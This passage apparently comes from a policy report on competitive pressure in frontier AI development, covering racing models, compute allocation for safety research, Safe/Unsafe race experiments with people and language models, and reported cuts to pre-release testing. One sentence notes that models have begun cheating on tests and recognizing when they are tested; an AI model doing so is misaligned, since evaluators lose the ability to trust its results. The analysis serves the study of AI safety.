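Each month of lead adds about the same amount to the leader's chance, 1.7 percentage points for the first month and 1.8 for the fourth. Public models that caught up after four months would therefore only slightly reduce the reason for level companies to gain a month on each other, but they would weaken the reason to extend a lead beyond four months, at least if rivals can build on them.

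Public models could also shrink the prize. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times B, the value of a company's business without it. If the prize were only as large as B, racing companies would cut capability research from 50 percent of their computation to 8.4 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. A common rule with at most a year's delay does only slightly better, at 47 percent. But customers who can run a nearly equal model themselves might also pay every AI company less, which would shrink B too. If the prize and B shrank in proportion, companies would race just as hard as before.

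Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a reason to expect the leader's advantage to shrink eventually. They compare the largest models with a model trained on a fixed budget of $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both, but the leader's spending also grows about 3.6-fold every year. A model's error in predicting text falls toward a floor as computation grows, and each tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of the error above that floor. With these figures, the gap in error widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the gap in computation keeps growing.

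The argument fits pretraining best. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on model-generated data, and post-training now uses a large share of the leading companies' computation. Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best model in a fixed price range has moved closer to the best model overall, but a comparison of models of similar size was inconclusive. Even a small difference in error might decide a contest between rivals.

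### If every company published everything

A proposition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concerns a more extreme kind of openness, in which every company publishes all its capability findings at once. All companies then work from one shared frontier, which advances with their average research share, z. Each company's expected value is

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

The symbols are the same as in the racing model, with T as the date when the takeoff ends. Since no company can get ahead of another, each wins the prize with probability 1/N no matter how much research it does, so the prize no longer gives companies a reason to go faster.

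Publication also makes each company take the full hazard into account. If one of three companies raises its research share by three points, the average rises by one point, which brings forward the shared arrival date and adds to the shared hazard as much as if all three had raised their shares by one point. The company gets all the benefit of the earlier date and bears all of the added hazard, so it slows down as much as it would under a common rule, and average research falls to 0.06 percent of computation.

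Real releases differ from this ideal in three ways. A company that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, so some of the competition returns. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry it. And foreign rivals can read whatever domestic companies publish, which the model leaves out.

Today's public models are even further from the ideal because they come mostly from companies behind the frontier. Public weights let others use and adapt a model but don't reveal everything its developer learned in making it. In the theoretical model, catastrophe comes from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so it leaves out the danger that someone will download a public model and misuse it. The proposition shows what would remove the gain from getting ahead, but public models that arrive four months late only limit that gain.

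### Requiring more safety research

Instead of limiting capability research, a rule could require every company to do more safety research. In the takeoff model, companies respond by also doing more capability research. If each must raise its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of computation, racing companies raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If the required safety share is 25 percent, capability research rises to 75 percent, which is all the remaining computation, and the probability falls to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

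Safety research makes speed less dangerous, so companies gain less from waiting and race harder. They also race harder if safety research becomes more productive. If companies learned 25 percent more from it each month and kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which leaves the probability at 66 percent and cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

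The 75 percent result unrealistically assumes that a company loses nothing by not serving customers. A company that spends 25 percent of its computation on safety and 75 percent on capability research has none left for them. A real company would have to keep serving customers, so it could probably offset less of the required safety work. The calculation is still a reason to measure speed as well as safety spending after such a rule takes effect.

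### Who gives up the computation

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to a single company and again includes customers. The company starts with 50 percent of its computation in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator wants to make the takeoff as safe as possible by moving computation into safety research, and must decide whether to take that computation from customers or from capability research.

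The regulator can deprive customers of at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and can delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Taking computation from customers reduces the service they receive now, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives.

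Another drawback of slowing research is that it delays the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs capability research and can use that computation for something else. If customers can use all of it at once, their share jumps to 95 percent, and delay postpones the jump. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and delay only postpones better models. The table shows the best fixed division of computation in each case.

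| Customers' share after the takeoff | Capability research | Safety research | Customers during the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

If customers can use all the computation freed when the takeoff ends, the computation for extra safety research should come from their share, and capability research should continue at full speed. If they can't, it should come from capability research. The answer changes when customers can use about 63.5 percent of the computation after the takeoff. The timing of the company's safety research matters more than whose share it comes from. If the regulator can vary the shares over time, so that most of the extra safety research comes early, the probability falls to 51 percent with no cut to capability research.

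Three assumptions largely determine whether capability research or customers should give up computation. If research starts with more than 64 percent of computation, it should give some up no matter what customers can use, because losing one percentage point then causes less delay. If it starts with less than 42 percent, customers should give up computation in either case. Gan cites financial statements in which Anthropic reported that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computation in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more points toward slowing research, but it also includes free users and internal use.

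Whether to take computation from research or from serving customers also depends on how strongly research speed responds to computation. Gan assumes that halving research computation cuts research speed by about 29 percent. If the effect is much smaller, the computation should come from research because the delay would be small, but if speed falls almost in proportion to computation, it should come from serving customers.

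The least certain assumption is how much customers value additional service. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of its amount. If the value levels off faster, taking computation from customers soon sacrifices a lot of value, and it should be better to take it from research instead. If the value levels off more slowly, it should be better to take computation from customers, even when they can't use any more of it after the takeoff. Short-run estimates of demand for language models suggest that the value levels off quickly, but demand may respond more over a longer period.

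The result also depends on how much computation customers receive after the takeoff compared with during it. Suppose customers can use more computation at any time, but their share returns to 45 percent once the takeoff ends. The best plan with a single change in shares then nearly stops capability research halfway through the takeoff and gives customers 93 percent of the computation. This delays the end of the takeoff by 9.6 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 38.6 percent. Gan attributes much of this gain to the assumption that the company withdraws service from customers when the takeoff ends.

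A company under a training restraint might be able to redirect its chips before the takeoff ends. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computation as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has usually exceeded what the company could supply. But in the filing Gan quotes, Anthropic also warns that some of its leased capacity might not suit a different use.

Gan's model contains only one company and represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on delay, so it does not show what happens when several companies move chips to customers at once. Two companies with spare chips and a shared pool of customers would have reason to cut prices or offer more computation per answer. Their situation would be closer to that of the firms competing for a single prize of 160.

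## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

The models described so far mostly assume that companies calculate their best strategy. Experiments can show what people actually do in a race, though on a much smaller scale, with strangers playing online for a few pounds. Researchers have run very few such experiments about AI, and the main one uses a game based on evolutionary models.

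### Where the game comes from

In evolutionary game theory, players copy whoever earns more, with some mistakes and experimentation, rather than calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this to developers racing through a fixed number of steps toward a large prize. At each step, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. A developer that always skips them loses everything with probability p. If the prize is large and close, the developers earn more as a group by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between the two thresholds, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would earn more if everyone were safe, so a rule that binds all the developers would help. Below 33 percent,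 the same rule would lower the developers' earnings, which are all that this calculation counts. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) let developers compete only with their neighbors in a network. Unsafe play became rarer when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, so regulating those few might make the whole race safer.

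### The Safe/Unsafe game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, The Anh Han, who also worked on both evolutionary models, and Elias Fernández Domingos tried a version of the game on people. Each participant ran a fictional company against one randomly chosen competitor. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned each player some experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2:

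| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most progress then won 100 units, and tied companies got 50 each. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group.

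The next table shows what a player can expect to earn if neither player ever changes its choice.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so choosing Unsafe is hardly reckless. At 60 and 90 percent, two Safe players do best, but a Safe player with an Unsafe rival would earn more by switching to Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is easy to exploit, because a rival who chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterward finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a 60 percent maximum, that rival's risk of a setback is under 7 percent.

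### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no clear difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent and 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent. In another planned test, the researchers found no sign that people who like gambles, as measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, chose Unsafe more often.

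All the other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. They added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk at this stage, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.049 (the chance of a gap at least this large if the risk level made no difference). About 69 percent of the 10-percent-risk group also came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60-percent-risk group, and the researchers collected the data months apart. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

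The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. When a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants may have been copying their rivals, or some pairs may have been riskier from the start. In a second regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the effect just misses significance. Participants who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, though this effect is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

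The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. That result is just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). After their own Unsafe move, however, participants tended to choose Unsafe more the further ahead they were. In a simpler regression that pools all these situations, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play, although not reliably.

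This mixed result is not surprising. People get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who were inclined to choose it anyway. The rules also give trailing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners risk a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect 2.4 units instead of 1, or 2 instead of 0.6, without that risk.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. A comparison group playing alone, with the same payments and risks, would have helped measure this. A player's setback also couldn't hurt anyone else, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns harm to people outside the race.

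The researchers then built a new evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When successful strategies spread quickly, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels, far from what participants did. The model fits their behavior best when it assumes that players imitate success only weakly and often switch strategies at random, so it describes the data loosely and provides little test of the theory.

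### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. Han and Domingos also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

A model can reply "Safe" or "Unsafe" without understanding the game, so the researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, questions about it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the right payment for one round. But it worked out a race's current state from its history only 37 percent of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it verified arithmetic, its overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent.

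They did not give this test to the seven models whose behavior they compared, so those models may have understood the game better.

The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds: 17 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Google Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent, close to GPT-5.4-nano. But the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people would do next, barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Sonnet 5 was the model most like people in this respect.

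A low rate of Unsafe choices is also a poor measure of caution. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly what the payoffs reward. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level, so it may not have been responding to the risk at all.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding companies also changed the payments and lengthened the prompt, so it is unclear from these results whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

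With no instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the researchers told it to be tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when trailing, 63 percent of the time versus 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had often played Unsafe, and the human data are difficult to interpret for the same reason. A model's assigned attitude to risk mattered far more than its position. Changing the description from most cautious to most risk-tolerant raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

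Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory because they did not plan the comparisons in advance and many of the groups were small. In races with three to five players, they ran only ten games for each combination of model, risk level and number of players. In a separate test, Qwen changed its choices when the researchers described the same game through different stories and replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. It correctly answered only 12.5 percent of the questions about updating the game's state in that version, so its choices there reveal little about strategy. These results are better evidence about how language models handle a long game than about how companies race.

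### If a rule froze the race

Nobody has tested a restraint in the Safe/Unsafe game, but its payoffs suggest how one might affect leaders and laggards. Suppose a rule freezes both companies' progress partway through a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, while the round payments and setback risk continue. The leader is now sure to win. Another Unsafe round would earn it 1.4 units more than a Safe one, but would add 6.7 percentage points to its chance of losing more than 100 units, an expected loss of about 7 units, so it should choose Safe. The laggard can't win and faces no setback, so it should choose Unsafe in every remaining round.

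A cap at the level of today's best models would let laggards keep improving until they reached it. With the leader stopped, they would catch up even in Safe rounds. If the two companies drew level, each would expect to win 50 units and so have something to lose again. Another Unsafe round would then gain each company 1.4 units but lose it about 4 in expectation, so both should choose Safe. But the leader's expected prize would fall by half, and in a real market it would look for another way to stay ahead.

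These calculations assume that players only want to maximize their earnings. If people instead copy their rivals, a common rule could help by stopping each company from seeing the other take risks. But a leader that copies its rival could also start taking risks again because a frozen laggard never stopped taking them. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, even the frozen leader would gain slightly by choosing Unsafe, so a freeze would not stop either company from taking risks.

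### Testing displacement directly

No published experiment seems to cap one way of competing while leaving another open. *Grind or Gamble?* comes fairly close. It studies contests in which players choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take, but it varies the prizes and restricts neither choice.

An experiment could use the previous section's contest between equal firms to test displacement. In every round, each player in a pair would get 60 units to divide among training, products, safety testing and savings. Training and products would improve the odds of winning, while testing would reduce the chance of a setback in which both players lose a fixed sum. After ten rounds, half the pairs would learn that neither player may spend more than 5 units on training. The other half would continue without a cap as a control group.

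Some pairs would compete for separate prizes of 100 for training and 60 for products, and others for a single prize of 160 that either activity could win. The theory predicts that the cap will raise product spending only for the pairs with a single prize. A player who cares only about money would test equally with or without the cap, because the cap does not change how much a unit of testing saves. If capped players did test more, they would be spending some of the freed money on safety for reasons that the contest models leave out.

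The experimenters could give one randomly chosen player in some pairs a head start, to separate the effect of falling behind from the habits that put people behind. They could then compare a rule that freezes both players' positions with one that stops the leader and lets the other player catch up.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. The gap between the 10 and 60 percent groups in the Safe/Unsafe game was about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size between two conditions, the experimenters would need up to about 136 pairs in each, compared with 49 to 70 pairs per group in the original. The four main combinations of prize and cap would take almost 1,100 people. Paying each of them the original's maximum of £7 would cost less than £8,000, plus the recruitment website's fees and the cost of the head-start pairs. The experimenters would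 still have to decide how easily products can replace training in the contest, and only evidence from the AI market could show whether their choice was realistic.

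## What AI companies have cut under competition

Outsiders know much less about real companies than the researchers knew about their players. Most of what the public knows about companies' safety effort comes from leaks, from testers who work with the companies, and from the companies' own written policies.

### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for testing new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had eight sources, who described fewer resources as well as less time. One tester called the short deadlines reckless. Some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously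 for risks such as models helping people make biological weapons.

OpenAI answered that it still put safety first and now relied on automated tests and on tests of near-final versions of its models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI had published a new version four days after the newspaper's story. In it, the company says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often. It therefore runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, only when its safety advisers want more evidence.

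This explanation has some merit. A company that once tested one model for six months and now tests 26 models for a week each does about as much testing in total. But some tests take longer than a week. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, and when it rewrote its safety policy, it explained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end (Anthropic, 2026). Tests of a near-final version also miss whatever the last round of post-training adds.

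In July 2026, some outside testers made a similar complaint about the industry in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they had far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Companies often gave several testers one shared connection with a cap on use, so none of them could run large tests in the time available. Axios names no company that shortened access, does not say how many testers complained, and includes no company response about the deadlines. Companies grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. He attributes the short deadlines to that dependence.

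Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that Google had already tested it for safety. She said Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for the same kind of document, because it did not consider the model part of the frontier. Without these documents, outsiders can't check whether a company ran the tests, though it may have.

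### Computation for alignment research

Reports of cuts to alignment research are rarer. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computation it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead that team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computation and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike gave no figures and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his account deserves the same caution as other departing employees' complaints. He also blamed products, not bigger training runs, for taking priority over his team's work.

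### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

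The clause makes some sense, because OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help people break into computer networks if anyone can already download a model that will. But a rival with no safeguards sets a very low minimum, and several developers who each add a little risk could together add a lot. Downloadable models near the frontier are the most likely to trigger the clause, because their safeguards are easy to remove. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change under the clause so far.

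Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. When its safety advisers judge whether a release's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, with no exception for what rivals did, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made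 no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. Its tests often left it unclear whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the old requirements may be impossible for any single company to meet. RAND, a policy research organization, had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

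In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment, but only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it has done so.

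Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a leader takes the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's promise to match the others does not apply if even one competitor is careless, and its promise to wait probably does not apply if a competitor is a few weeks behind. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it lists safeguards it plans to maintain whatever rivals do. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

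METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that of the 12 companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, only nine had set conditions for halting the release of a model, and only eight had set conditions for halting its development. Anthropic was in both groups because of a policy that it replaced two months later.

Companies have explained some changes to these policies without mentioning rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered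 sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model's weights and that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

### What employees say about the pressure

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It refers to "intense competitive pressure" but gives no examples of tests that a company shortened or research that it dropped.

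*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's July 28 copy of the list of names and comments, includes some personal comments that are more specific. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", although he did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to force all the companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Neither gave a specific example, and Wolverton was describing an impression, so their comments are weak evidence about any particular company but better evidence of how the pressure looks to employees.

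Other signatories disagree about where the pressure comes from and what to do about it. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the larger threat. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, worries that many pause proposals would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems, which would "slow access without slowing the frontier". This would be displacement from public releases to private models rather than from training to products.

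The list is also a lopsided sample, since Anthropic and OpenAI employees made up about three quarters of the 1,134 signatories on July 28 (533 and 330 respectively). Nobody knows how many employees read the statement and declined to sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Companies have an interest in the claim that none of them can slow down alone, because it excuses them for not doing so. But many signatories probably own shares or options that a slowdown would make less valuable, which makes their support more credible.

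Jacob Coxon signed the statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Such audits would bind competitors too, so a company that wanted relief from competitive pressure would have some reason to support them.

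### The race to the top

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies more careful. In a "race to the top," he explains, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and lets ordinary market forces spread it, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

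Amodei concedes that a race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a race to the top counteracts it. He gives no figures for how often the recruitment effect works, and he runs Anthropic, which the argument makes look good. He also admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' standards but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. If he's right about that influence, a training restraint that let rivals catch up with Anthropic would slow the field but reduce Anthropic's influence over their standards.

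Safety work has grown in ways outsiders can see. Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers, which it has used on its more capable models since May 2025. Some other companies later adopted similar filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. The number of published safety policies rose from one in September 2023 to 12 by December 2025. Anthropic now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

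AI companies adopted safety policies partly because of their rivals' example, but outside groups and governments also played a part. METR had proposed such policies before Anthropic adopted the first one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments got 16 companies to promise safety policies. Four more joined later, but only 12 companies had published a policy by the end of 2025. California and the European Union have since begun to require such policies.

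A company can also have a safety policy without spending more time on testing. Its total spending on safety could rise every year while safety's share of its spending fell. Amodei's mechanism works best for things a company can show to recruits and customers, and nobody outside sees how many days a company spent testing a model. Competition could therefore improve documents and filters while shortening tests.

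### Which cuts a training restraint would reach

The cases come from different stages of a model's development, and the stage affects whether restraining training would help. The last column of the table gives a judgment rather than a finding.

| Stage | What the company cut or loosened | Reason the company gave | Would the pressure remain under a training restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | OpenAI's team ran short of computation, according to Leike | None for the shortage | Partly, because products also compete for chips |
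| Decision to train | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Rivals would carry on, tests were ambiguous, and some requirements needed government help | Much less, if the rule bound every rival |
| Security of weights | Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal the weights | Yes, for models that already exist |
| Testing before release | OpenAI cut months to days | Automated tests and more frequent releases | Yes |
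| Outside testing | Unnamed companies cut weeks to days | None reported | Yes |
| Safety documents | Google published late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | One model was experimental, and the other was not at the frontier | Yes |
| Safeguards at release | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's unsafe release | The rival's model has already raised the risk | Yes, and public models could trigger the change |

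Most of the documented cuts come just before release. A training restraint would not remove the reason for them, since a company could still gain customers by releasing an improved version of an existing model a week earlier. A restraint might even deepen these cuts. OpenAI says it moved to faster, automated testing partly because reasoning methods allowed more frequent releases with less training. If an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would have a reason to rely even more on post-training, and so to release small improvements often and test each one briefly. OpenAI's account is one company's explanation of one change, but it is the closest thing to evidence on record that such a shift reduces safety effort.

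Alignment research is different because it is mainly short of time. Commenting on the employees' statement, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A restraint that actually slowed capability would give these teams more time with each generation of models, even without new hires or more chips. It would do less about the shortage of chips that Leike described, because alignment researchers would still have to compete for any chips freed from training with the products he thought took priority.

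The evidence is weakest on internal deployment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. But the reports of shortened testing all concern tests before public release. Companies may have been more careful with internal deployment, or the people who saw them be less careful may not have talked to reporters.

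### Competition, cost or ignorance

Companies gave testers less time and loosened some of their rules while they were competing hard, but the record does not show that they would have tested longer without rivals. The best evidence that competition mattered is in the written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both make the company's own precautions depend on what rivals do. However, a company that has loosened a rule has a reason to blame its rivals, because the change looks better if they forced it. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears has not arisen, so its rewrite shows a response to what rivals might do, not to anything they had done.

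Cost could explain part of the shorter and thinner testing. As models improve, they do too well on old tests, and bigger tests use more computation. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require buying details of undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A company with no competitors would face the same prices. The caps on testers' use of models are harder to attribute to either cost or competition, because a company could sell the saved computation to customers.

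Some changes also reflect how little companies know about testing their models. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the longest gap between full evaluations of its models from three months to six, or until their effective computation had grown fourfold. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognize when they are being tested, which makes the results of even long tests harder to interpret.

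These causes overlap. Anthropic couldn't settle how much its models add to biological risk, partly because the science is hard and new models kept arriving before the studies ended. Slower progress would have made the studies more useful, whatever the reason for the speed.

Companies could help separate the causes of shorter testing by publishing how many days they tested each model. Researchers could then compare those figures with rivals' release dates. If tests got shorter just before or after a rival's launch, but not when a model was merely expensive or difficult to test, competition would be the likely cause. Without those figures, researchers can still look at what rivals did when one company publicly slowed down.

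## The pauses of 2026 and what rivals did

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some work on their strongest models and announced it publicly. Rivals kept working through all of these pauses, so they are a partial test of what happens when one frontier company holds back. But nobody designed them as experiments, and they differed in what they stopped, for how long and why.

| When | What stopped | What continued | What rivals released around then | Who could check |
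|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Access for selected defenders, and sales of other Claude models | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anyone could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knew how large a lead it had |
| August | OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning (two weeks) and its largest planned reinforcement learning run (until August 28) | The release of GPT-6 Astra, from September 3 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | OpenAI |
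| August | Anthropic's training in higher-risk environments (several weeks) | The release of Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, and perhaps METR, which had staff inside from August 12 |
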